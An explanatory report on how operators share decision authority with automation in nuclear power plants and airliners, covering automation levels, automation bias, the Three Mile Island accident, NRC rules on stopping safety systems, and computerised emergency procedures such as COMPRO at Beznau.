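# How machine advice is combined with operators' decisions in nuclear power plants and aircraft

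## Who controls a reactor or an aircraft, and how a machine can take part

Small crews run nuclear power plants and fly airliners. For decades they have worked with machines that warn them, diagnose faults, recommend actions, act by themselves or block the crew's actions. Here, "operator" means the person responsible for controlling the plant or aircraft, either a licensed reactor operator or a pilot. "Advice" means any machine output meant to shape that person's decision, including warning lights and recommended courses. Most of these machines are conventional automation, which follows rules engineers wrote in advance and produces the same output from the same inputs. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, is new to both industries.

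Decision authority is the right to decide what happens when the operator and the machine differ. It is of little use to a crew that lacks the time or information to exercise it.

### The people at the controls

An American reactor in operation must have at least two operators and two senior operators on every shift. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its staffing rule in July 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. US federal regulations define a senior operator as someone licensed both to manipulate the controls and to direct the licensed work of other operators.

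The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for the commission's inspectors and examiners, describes how a typical plant divides the work. Two reactor operators handle the main panels. One, the operator at the controls, watches the instruments, makes routine adjustments to power, water level and pressure, and may not leave the area until a colleague takes over. The other runs tests and handles anything that would distract the first from the instruments. A unit supervisor, who is a senior operator, commands the unit. The shift manager is responsible for the whole plant and, in an emergency, directs the response until a designated manager takes over. Unlicensed operators run the equipment outside the control room.

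The crew also includes a shift technical advisor, a post the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island so that every crew would have someone with expertise in reactor physics and thermodynamics. The advisor does not need an operator's licence. When conditions become abnormal, the advisor gives an independent assessment, while the supervisor and the shift manager remain in command. A machine that can recommend actions but not take them has a similar role.

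For most of a shift, the plant runs steadily and the operators watch it. When one of the hundreds of alarm tiles lights up unexpectedly, an operator silences the horn, reports the alarm to the supervisor, takes any immediate action and looks for other alarms that arrived at the same time. The crew then works through the written procedure for that alarm, which includes checking a second instrument to confirm that the alarm is valid. A reactor trip, or rapid shutdown, can set off so many alarms that the crew suspends this routine and sorts them by importance.

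Control rooms deliberately require more approval for changing a reactor's power than for protecting the reactor. To change power, an operator needs the supervisor's approval and a check by another licensed operator. But an operator who sees the reactor's safety in jeopardy should trip it by hand without asking anyone. Operators may also act without approval to start a safety system that failed to start automatically, or to take over a faulty automatic controller when time is critical.

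An airliner normally has two pilots, a captain and a first officer, who divide the work by task as well as by rank. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and speed, either by hand or by giving targets to the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, speaks up when something departs from the plan, talks to air traffic control and reads the checklists. The two commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain has the final say in either role. In cruise, the autopilot makes continual small corrections while the pilots supervise it and track fuel, weather and route, but near the ground they may have only seconds to make a decision.

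A reactor crew in doubt can shut the reactor down, although the core still needs cooling afterwards. Pilots have no equivalent option in flight. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used an aircraft in the air as her example of a process that can't simply be stopped, so a person or machine must keep it stable.

### Four kinds of work for a machine

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens sorted the work machines can take over into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. If the water level in a reactor is falling, sensors gather information by measuring the level and displaying it on a screen. Software analyses that information by calculating how soon the level will reach a limit. A system that recommends starting a standby pump chooses an action, and a system that starts the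 pump carries one out.

A machine can do nearly all of one kind of work and very little of another. An autopilot, for example, can hold a heading that a pilot chose. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a study from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a prototype AI system that mainly helps with the choice. It advises crews who must divert to another airport because of bad weather or a closure, weighing fuel, distance, runway length and passengers' connections. The crew negotiate a solution with the system but remain in charge.

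The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale for it, with ten levels, which they devised for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts without regard to the person. Treating the four functions separately shows that better sensors and displays can increase automation while leaving the operator's choice untouched, whereas a single scale implies that every increase takes some control from the operator.

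Such schemes are safer to use as a vocabulary than as a theory, because they may not predict what crews actually do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems. That would explain why the models' predictions differ from what researchers observe in real settings.

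### Who has the last word

A machine that chooses or carries out actions can stand in five different relations to the operator. In order of decreasing human control, they are:

1. Advice only. The machine informs, diagnoses or recommends, and the operator must do the rest. One of the EUROCONTROL study's prototypes directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, and the pilot stays in charge throughout.
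2. Action after consent. The machine prepares an action and carries it out once the operator approves.
3. Action unless vetoed. The machine goes ahead unless the operator objects. A prototype assistant for remote control towers takes over repetitive tasks on these terms, and the human controller can veto certain of its actions.
4. Action with later override. The machine acts at once, and the operator can stop or reverse what it does. Autopilots work this way, and so do the automatic controllers that reactor operators take over by hand when they fail.
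5. Action the operator cannot stop. The machine's action takes effect whatever the operator does. Some flight control software limits pilots' inputs in this way.

The word "override" is ambiguous because either a person or a machine can do it. A pilot overrides the autopilot by disconnecting it, and flight control software overrides a pilot by limiting an input.

The operator is in the loop when the machine only advises or acts only after the operator consents, so its proposals take effect only through what the operator decides or does. The operator is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the operator watches and can veto its action or override it later. If the operator cannot stop the machine, its designers have decided in advance what happens when the two disagree. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency grades AI systems on a similar scale with six categories.

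If the operator does not respond because they are busy, confused or looking elsewhere, a machine that needs consent does nothing, while a machine that awaits a veto proceeds. Startle disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. During that time, a consent rule withholds the machine's help even if the machine is right, and a veto rule lets it act even if it is wrong.

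Bainbridge judged that people can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, such as those in a pressurised water reactor, she held that only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that they should not build the process.

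### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong machine advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Examples are a pilot who acts on a false warning without checking the other instruments, and a reactor operator who sees no alarm and concludes that nothing is wrong. Experimenters have measured the effect in pilots.

The opposite error is to reject correct advice. Nuisance alarms, which sound repeatedly for no good reason, make this error more likely. The NRC warns reactor crews that it is human nature to attribute a new alarm to the same cause as the earlier ones. With AI, pilots may also be unable to follow how a system reached its answer. If training cannot teach them to, they must either come to trust the system or reject its advice.

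Workload affects both errors, perhaps unhelpfully. Bainbridge cites a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, who observed that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In a study by Ephrath that she also cites, computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Telling operators to "always verify" can therefore use up the attention that the advice was supposed to save.

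### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's short paper remains the classic statement of how automation affects the people who supervise it, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still takes it as a starting point. She begins with designers who think people are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which cause problems in operation. They also automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

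Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that monitoring does not maintain. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge decays as well, because people retrieve efficiently only what they use often. Operators also need a sense of the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators don't have that time when an automatic controller fails, and the process is probably already behaving abnormally by then, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

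Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms can watch instead, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task when engineers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator cannot check such a computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

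Her remedies include regular manual control, simulator practice and automatic systems that fail obviously. She also wanted computers to work by methods and at a pace that people can follow if they must check the computers' decisions, even if this makes the computers less efficient. This was an early argument for what researchers now call transparency, the extent to which a display shows what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

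American regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an annual examination to keep an active licence. But shifts at a plant that runs steadily offer little practice with emergencies, so the training programme has to provide it.

Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies, some of which complicate it. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported more planning during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they no longer had to fly by hand. Automation can free people's attention for difficult situations while eroding the skills they need to handle them.

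### When the pair does better than the operator alone

A simple formula shows how the quality of the advice and the operator's response to it combine:

correct decisions = p×a + (1−p)×r

p is the chance that the advice is right, a is the chance that the operator follows right advice, and r is the chance that the operator rejects wrong advice and acts correctly. The formula assumes that rejecting right advice leads to error, which is about right if only one action would work. If several would, the formula underestimates the operator's chance of acting correctly.

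In an invented example, an operator working alone is right 90% of the time, and a machine's advice is right 95% of the time. If the operator follows 98% of the right advice and corrects half of the wrong advice, the pair is right in 0.95×0.98 + 0.05×0.5 = 95.6% of cases. If the operator follows only 90% of the right advice, the pair is right in 88% of cases, which is worse than the operator alone. The pair matches the operator alone when the operator follows about 92% of the right advice.

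| Operator's response (invented numbers) | a | r | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows most right advice, catches half the wrong advice | 0.98 | 0.50 | 95.6% |
| Rejects more of the right advice | 0.90 | 0.50 | 88.0% |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 95.0% |
| Ignores the machine and is right 90% of the time regardless | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90.0% |

The operator who accepts all advice scores almost as well as the one who checks it carefully. Wrong advice is rare in this example, so raising a by one percentage point increases average accuracy nineteen times as much as raising r by one point. If average accuracy were all that mattered, it would be sensible to tell operators to accept all advice.

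That conclusion holds only if all errors are equally serious, and in a reactor or an aircraft they are not. Accepting one wrong recommendation in an emergency can outweigh many small gains on ordinary days. The formula also treats r as a fixed number. If Bainbridge is right, r falls as the machine improves, because the operator gets less practice and the cases the machine still gets wrong are the difficult ones.

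## Automatic reactor protection and the Three Mile Island accident

A protection system automatically shuts a reactor down or starts its safety systems when measurements cross set limits. It is simple, conventional automation that acts without the crew's consent and does not diagnose the problem. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a protection system correctly started emergency cooling, but the operators cut the flow to a trickle because they believed the reactor held too much water. Much of American practice on when a crew may stop a safety system dates from the months after the accident.

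### Sensors, votes and breakers

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes a common design for pressurised water reactors. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Between two and four instruments measure each quantity that matters for safety. Each instrument belongs to a channel with its own wiring, equipment rack and power supply. An electronic switch in the channel compares the reading with a limit, and its output drops to zero when the reading reaches that limit.

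For example, the manual gives a high limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch for coolant pressure. Four channels measure the pressure, and the logic circuits trip the reactor when any two channels reach the limit. The circuits cut the power that keeps the trip breakers closed. The breakers open and cut the current to the mechanisms holding up the control rods, so the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. Two complete sets of logic circuits do this in parallel, each with its own breaker, and opening either breaker is enough to drop the rods.

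A channel carries power in normal operation, so losing power has the same effect on the logic as a reading beyond the limit. Loss of power is the most likely fault, and it moves the reactor towards shutdown. The same kind of logic starts emergency cooling, but cooling is harder to protect against a loss of power because the pumps need electricity.

Why not let a single sensor trip the reactor? As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains, multiple channels let technicians test the system while the reactor runs, and they keep one faulty sensor from shutting down a healthy plant. The arithmetic is short. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of staying silent when it should signal, and a 1% chance of signalling when it should not, and suppose the channels fail independently. With four channels and a two-vote rule, the system misses a needed trip only if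 at least three channels stay silent:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or about 4 in a million

It trips falsely if at least two channels signal wrongly:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006, or about 6 in 10,000

Other arrangements do worse on one count or the other.

| Arrangement (each channel fails 1% of the time) | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
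| Either of two channels | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two of three channels | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two of four channels | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Any one of three, with the fourth in test and counted as a vote to trip | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 |

The last row describes a test on one channel of a four-channel system. The technician sets the channel's output to "tripped", which protects the plant better than usual but means that a single stray signal would shut it down.

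These figures assume that channels fail independently, but a shared cause can make real channels fail together. A technician can make the same calibration error on all four instruments, a design flaw can affect every copy of a component, and in digital systems the same software error can be in every channel. Suppose that one channel failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all four at once. The chance of a missed trip from that cause alone is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is about 25 times the figure for independent failures. Adding more identical channels would hardly reduce it. Designers therefore keep the channels physically apart and measure different quantities, so that if the pressure channels fail together, another measurement will usually trip the reactor before serious damage occurs.

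### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97% power when a pump feeding water to the steam generators stopped at 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. Two seconds later the turbine shut down automatically. Less heat was now leaving the reactor, so its coolant grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to let steam and water escape. Eight seconds after the pump stopped, the protection system tripped the reactor, which ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay kept heating the core.

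Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The crew took it to mean that the valve had shut. The reactor lost coolant through the open valve for the next two hours and 22 minutes.

A second fault added to the confusion. Three emergency pumps had started, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. An operator, Craig Faust, opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that, apart from distracting the crew, the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

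The gauge that most misled the operators, which showed the water level in the pressuriser, was accurate. The pressuriser was a tank above the reactor, partly filled with water, with a cushion of steam on top that controlled the pressure of the whole system. Its water level normally indicated how much coolant there was. According to the NRC, the reactor vessel had no level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. From 48 seconds into the accident, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, a combination the operators had not met in the plant or in simulator training.

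About two minutes in, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, the part of the emergency cooling system that can force water into a reactor still under pressure. Two large pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Roughly two and a half minutes later another operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. (NRC's *Reactor Scram Followed by a Safety Injection at Three Mile Island*, an early notice, put the delay at about five minutes.)

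Frederick, like other operators, had learned never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water and lose the steam cushion. Without that cushion, pressure is hard to control and may damage the system. When he saw the water level rising fast, he concluded that too much water was being injected. This was a sensible inference given his training and a working gauge. But falling pressure and a steady coolant temperature after injection had started indicated a leak, and he had not been trained to recognise that pattern.

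At five and a half minutes the coolant began to boil. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there kept rising as the reactor emptied. The crew responded by draining more water through the normal outlet. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 700 gallons a minute were then leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through the drain, while only 50 were coming in. The loss must have slowed later, because the commission's total of about 32,000 gallons for the first 100 minutes averages 320 a minute. At either rate, the two injection pumps at full flow would have replaced the lost water.

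There were more signs that the valve was open. At 4:11 an alarm reported high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. At 4:15 a disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 285°F, and under one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. But the valve, or one near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, so the crew were used to readings close to 200. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, attributed the high temperature to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The crew also faced more than 100 alarms in the first minutes, and Faust told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

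Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew feared that the pumps or pipes would break. Following their training, they stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve behind the stuck one. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one explanation Frederick gave was that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Nobody restored full injection for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water. Parts of the core reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more, and about half of it melted.

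The commission judged that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps on. The automatic system correctly started the pumps at a pressure limit, but it gave no explanation that the operators could weigh against their own theory of what was happening. They saw no reason to trust a pressure switch over that theory, so they overrode the system.

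Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, had foreseen the danger. In February 1978 he urged colleagues to let operators stop high-pressure injection only when the low-pressure pumps had been supplying more water than the high-pressure ones for ten minutes, or when pressure had recovered to normal and the coolant was no hotter than normal. He called the matter very serious. The company had not passed his advice on to its customers when the accident happened.

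### Conditions for stopping a safety system

On 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident, the NRC told owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure operators did not override the automatic actions of safety systems. If low pressure had started high-pressure injection, it had to stay on until the plant met one of two conditions. Either each of the two low-pressure pumps was delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes, or high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

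The second test directly addresses the mistake at Three Mile Island. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls, so the gap between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point shows whether steam can form in the core, which the level in the pressuriser does not. Frederick throttled the pumps after they had run for two and a half minutes of the required 20, about a minute before the gap closed to zero, so either half of the test would have stopped him.

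The flat ban lasted 16 days, until NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception for cases in which keeping a safety system running would itself make the plant unsafe, such as by threatening the reactor vessel. Cold water entering a hot steel vessel under high pressure can crack it. The bulletin also required crews to restart injection if they could not hold the 50-degree margin after shutting it off. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A*, issued for reactors of another make, contained the same exception but replaced the figure of 1,000 gallons with a flow that would "assure stable plant behavior", which leaves more to the crew's judgement.

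Regulators can misjudge an accident too. The April instructions also required crews to keep at least one main coolant pump running in each loop during high-pressure injection, an understandable reaction to the Three Mile Island crew's decision to stop them all. The NRC changed that instruction on 26 July in *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), in light of new information. It now told crews to stop all the pumps immediately if low pressure had tripped the reactor and started injection, because with some small leaks the pumps would drive out more water.

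Emergency procedures changed more slowly and more deeply. Before the accident, a crew had to identify the event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and then open the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure. Symptom-based procedures start from measurements instead, as protection systems always had. If the coolant is close to boiling, the crew restores injection, whatever the cause, and can look for the leak while the core stays covered. Many plants now display these procedures on computers that take in plant data.

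The NRC added a shift technical advisor to each crew and required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open and a meter showing the coolant's margin to boiling. Another addition, the safety parameter display, collects on one screen the few measurements that show whether the chain reaction is under control, the core is being cooled, and the barriers against a radioactive release are intact. It gives no commands but is meant to let a crew facing a hundred alarms see the state of the plant quickly. It would have helped at Three Mile Island only if someone had trusted the pressure and temperature readings over the water level reading.

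### How long the crew has

Another way to divide the work between automatic systems and operators is by time. Many countries' safety rules do not let designers rely on operator action in the first minutes of an accident. In German practice, this period is 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, and often do, but the safety analysis must show that the plant stays within its limits even if they spend the whole period working out what is wrong. Any action the plant needs during that time has to be automatic. Some newer reactor designs extend the period until no operator action is needed at all.

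American regulators rely more on a demonstration that operators can act in time than on a fixed figure. Before a plant can count on a manual action, analysts calculate the time available, from the start of the accident to the point where the plant would cross a safety limit. They estimate the time required by adding up the time it takes to notice the problem, diagnose it, find the procedure, operate the controls and wait for the equipment to respond. Crews test the estimate in a simulator, and the plant must keep it valid as procedures and equipment change. In its guidance on manual actions that back up digital protection systems, the NRC calls for closer review where the margin between the two times is less than 30 minutes.

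In a hypothetical case, the fuel is safe for 40 minutes and simulator crews take 12 to 25 minutes to start a pump, so the slowest crew has 15 minutes to spare. That may be enough for a simple action with an unmistakable alarm. That margin is small if the crew must first rule out another explanation, because a real crew at four in the morning may not be expecting trouble the way simulator crews are.

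Time-based rules guard against operators who act too late. At Three Mile Island the harmful action came early, and the core stayed covered for well over an hour afterwards, so a plant designed to meet a 30-minute rule could have had the same accident. The 1971 standard that the NRC manual lists for Westinghouse protection systems comes closer to guarding against such an action. It requires a protective action, once started, to finish even if the reading that triggered it returns to normal, and only a deliberate act by an operator may then reset the equipment.

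This is enough for a reactor trip, because the rods reach the bottom of the core within seconds and nobody can usefully object. Injection may need to run for hours, and "completion" then means little more than starting the pumps and opening the valves. After that, a person has to decide when the core has had enough water. The termination criteria specify the evidence for that decision.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

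While the NRC was restricting what crews could do to safety systems, it was also finding that its own requirements could prevent crews from taking actions they needed to take in an accident. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant runs and what its crew must do when equipment fails. Until 1983 the regulations allowed no departure from them. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memorandum from the commission's secretary with the proposed change to the regulations attached, gives an example from Three Mile Island. The plant had tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push water into the core. During the accident the crew needed to isolate the tanks to keep nitrogen out of the core, but the reactor was still at substantial pressure, and the specifications prohibited isolating them in that condition. Nobody had foreseen the need when the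 plant was licensed.

The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The plant must also telephone the NRC, before acting if time allows.

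An earlier proposal would have required the agreement of the most senior NRC staff available. The commission rejected this because it would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and because the NRC person on site might not be qualified to judge. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because, as he understood it, ordinary reactor operators were not trained in the reasons behind the specifications. The commission acknowledged that its draft gave little guidance on which emergencies would qualify, and asked for comments on this point.

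The licensed operator may not have the last word. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, passes the decision to depart to more senior managers if they are available. These managers need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement, so one of them could make the decision alone without the training in the specifications that Gilinsky mentioned. Some in the industry had questioned this reading because a template that many plants used for their security plans required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree. A plant may still choose that stricter arrangement.

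The permission applies only in emergencies. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that a plant must ask the commission for relief if a specification would force a pointless shutdown. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of the newer federal rules for commercial plants, includes the same emergency permission. At plants with some designs, a new category of generally licensed operator can give the approval.

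### When should operators be able to defeat protection?

Almost everywhere, these rules make protection easy to add and hard to remove. Any operator may trip the reactor. Under the newer rules, when a plant adjusts its output to follow demand on the grid, either an automatic system or an operator must be able to refuse a requested change that threatens safety. If the refusal is wrong, the owner loses some electricity.

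Safety injection is different because running it needlessly can do harm. In May 1978 the NRC reported that the Salem-1 reactor in New Jersey had had an unexpectedly large number of accidental injections, which operators had stopped after two to four and a half minutes. The supplier had told the owner that the nozzle where the water enters could take 50 injections at 40°F without excessive stress. If operators had been unable to stop the system, each accidental injection would have lasted longer. Frequent false starts can also make operators distrust the system, as nuisance alarms do.

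So operators need a way to stop injection, and the dispute is over what should justify using it. Requiring a more senior person's approval does little to prevent a mistake that both people make. Zewe outranked Frederick and read the plant the same way, so requiring Zewe's consent would probably have changed nothing. Even 50.54(x) might not have restrained them, since they thought they were preventing damage. A measured condition such as the 50-degree margin is stronger because it does not depend on what the crew believes is happening. But someone has to choose the right measurement in advance, and the reversal over the coolant pumps shows how easily experts can choose wrongly.

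Fixed criteria therefore suit accidents that engineers have analysed, while a senior operator's judgement is better for the rest. However, a crew may not know which kind of accident it is facing. The requirement to restart injection if the margin disappears is valuable because it limits the damage from a wrong decision to stop. At Three Mile Island, injection flow stayed low for about three hours.

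## Computerised emergency procedures that propose the next step

Nuclear operators rarely do anything important without a written procedure. *Empirical Insights on Operators' Procedure Following Behavior in Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the symptom-based emergency procedures adopted after Three Mile Island are highly prescriptive because they have to work without a diagnosis. In an emergency, the crew mostly decides whether the condition in each step holds, because the procedure's writers decided years earlier what to do in either case.

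A typical step in a paper procedure has two columns. The left column gives what the operators should find, such as a pressure above a certain value, and the right column gives what to do if they don't find it. The supervisor reads the step aloud, a board operator, who works at the control panels, reads the instrument and answers, and the supervisor decides which column applies. The crew must also remember the conditions that apply throughout the procedure, which are printed on a fold-out page. *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms* (Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe, 2015) describes paper procedures as long documents written to cover many plant conditions. Operators flip back and forth through them and can miss a step, especially after an interruption.

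A computerised procedure can take over much of this work. The software reads the pressure, compares it with the limit and shows which column applies and which step comes next. The crew then has to judge whether the computer's answer is right.

### Three types

The 2011 and 2022 editions of standard 1786, from the engineering society IEEE, divide these systems into three types. In February 2026, IEEE replaced the 2022 edition with *Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems*. The earlier editions were guides, which suggest possible approaches, whereas a recommended practice states the approach IEEE prefers.

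| Type | What the software does | What the operator must still confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1: display | Shows the procedure on a screen, with links between steps and procedures | Every reading, whether each condition holds, and which step comes next |
| 2: evaluation | Also shows live plant data and works out whether each condition holds | That the evaluation fits the plant and the proposed next step is right, before operating any controls |
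| 3: execution | Also has controls built into the procedure, and runs a set sequence of steps on the operator's command | That the sequence suits the situation, that it may continue past each hold point, and that the equipment responded |

Type 2 software gives advice, while Type 3 software acts once the operator consents, and one consent can cover several actions. Under all the guidance that Le Blanc and colleagues reviewed, the operator was free to choose the procedure and the path through it.

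The rules for interrupting an automatic sequence are less settled. Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring (2011), in *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, asked whether an operator should need the supervisor's agreement to override the software. They also found no guidance on handing over control at a shift change. A procedure during a shutdown can take 14 to 18 hours, longer than a shift, and at least one system gives control to a single operator, identified by a personal code or biometric data. If nobody reassigns control, the next shift may be unable to intervene.

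### Systems in service

In the 1990s the owner of Beznau, a Swiss plant with two pressurised water reactors, added computerised emergency procedures to its conventional control rooms. Westinghouse supplied the software, COMPRO, which is Type 2 and uses no machine learning. Emilie Roth and John O'Hara describe it in the NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002).

The shift supervisor works through the procedure on two monitors. One shows the current step, the computer's evaluation of it, and the readings and sub-steps behind that evaluation. The right-hand column appears only if the condition fails or the supervisor asks for it. A band above the step shows what the supervisor would otherwise have to remember, including cautions and the state of the critical safety functions, such as core cooling. A button at the bottom shows the proposed next move.

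The supervisor accepts the proposal by clicking the button or rejects it by opening any other step in any procedure from a menu, and COMPRO never advances without a click. COMPRO cannot operate equipment, so the supervisor tells the board operators what to do. For some steps that call for judgement, the designers left out COMPRO's evaluation and highlighted the step so that the supervisor would evaluate it.

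The rest of the crew checks independently. During the first emergency procedure, the board operators watch a separate alarm display and the conventional instruments. If a safety system has failed to start, they may start it without asking. A shift engineer, whose role resembles that of the American shift technical advisor, monitors the critical safety functions and checks that each change of procedure makes sense. If the computer fails, the supervisor switches to the paper procedures and the board operators go back to reading out values.

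Westinghouse developed COMPRO into the Computerized Procedures System. Le Blanc and colleagues report that the Sanmen AP1000 plant in China uses it. The system's main screen has three windows, which show a flowchart of the procedure, a summary of the current step and the logic behind that step. Operators can also open two procedures side by side, and tabs lead to six continuously updated diagrams, one for each critical safety function. When Le Blanc and colleagues wrote, nobody had published a report on how either Westinghouse system had performed in service.

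The French utility EDF built computerised control rooms for its four N4 reactors at Chooz and Civaux, which joined the grid between 1996 and 1999. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Feedback from computerized plants*, these reactors were the first in the world with fully computerised control, including the accident procedures. Tech Monitor describes four identical stations, for two operators, a plant manager and a safety engineer, with the same interface in normal operation and emergencies. When an alarm sounds, the system lists what the operators must do. It can also select the procedure automatically. Gertman and colleagues say this feature has worked well in France, but they did not expect to see it in the first American systems.

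Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Computerization a success* notes that the N4 control room computer has no safety classification, whereas the protection systems have the highest. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the designers had underestimated the flow of data, and that early versions of the computer system ran slowly in some conditions and had an above-normal rate of undetected faults. EDF installed more powerful equipment, filtered the data and tightened its specifications.

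### A step that rests on a failed sensor

In one training exercise for a Beznau crew, the computer and the other instruments disagreed. A channel measuring the reactor's power failed and gave a high reading, and the instructor left it in the computer's inputs, though he would normally have removed it. Later in the exercise, a small coolant leak tripped the reactor.

When the supervisor finished the first procedure, COMPRO checked the critical safety functions. Because of the high reading, it classified the reactor as still generating nuclear power, and one function turned red. The button at the bottom of the screen now proposed moving to the procedure for a reactor that has not shut down. The supervisor clicked it, possibly thinking that it led to the next step as usual. He later recalled that the computer had changed procedures by itself, which it cannot do.

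The new procedure soon called for emergency boration (pumping in boron to absorb neutrons). The shift engineer realised only then which procedure the crew was in. He had known all along that the red signal was false but had not noticed that the supervisor had acted on it. The crew checked other measurements, confirmed that the safety function was intact and left the procedure.

One bad channel was enough for COMPRO to propose the wrong procedure, whereas a protection system that needs two of four channels to agree would not have acted on this reading alone. The screen marked the data as poor, but the supervisor did not notice. Because the software could not start the boration itself, the crew had time to catch the mistake.

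### How five crews worked with the computer

Roth and O'Hara observed five Beznau crews of four to six people between July and September 1997, at a full-scale Westinghouse simulator in Pennsylvania. The crews were in their first week of simulator training with the new procedures and alarms. Each crew handled a steam line break, a ruptured steam generator tube, a small coolant leak and a loss of all feedwater. In one exercise per crew, the instructors switched off the new computers partway through the first procedure. All five crews switched to paper procedures without difficulty, but the accident was simple and the crews had long experience with paper.

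The observers saw COMPRO mislead a crew three times, including the case of the failed sensor. Each time the crew noticed.

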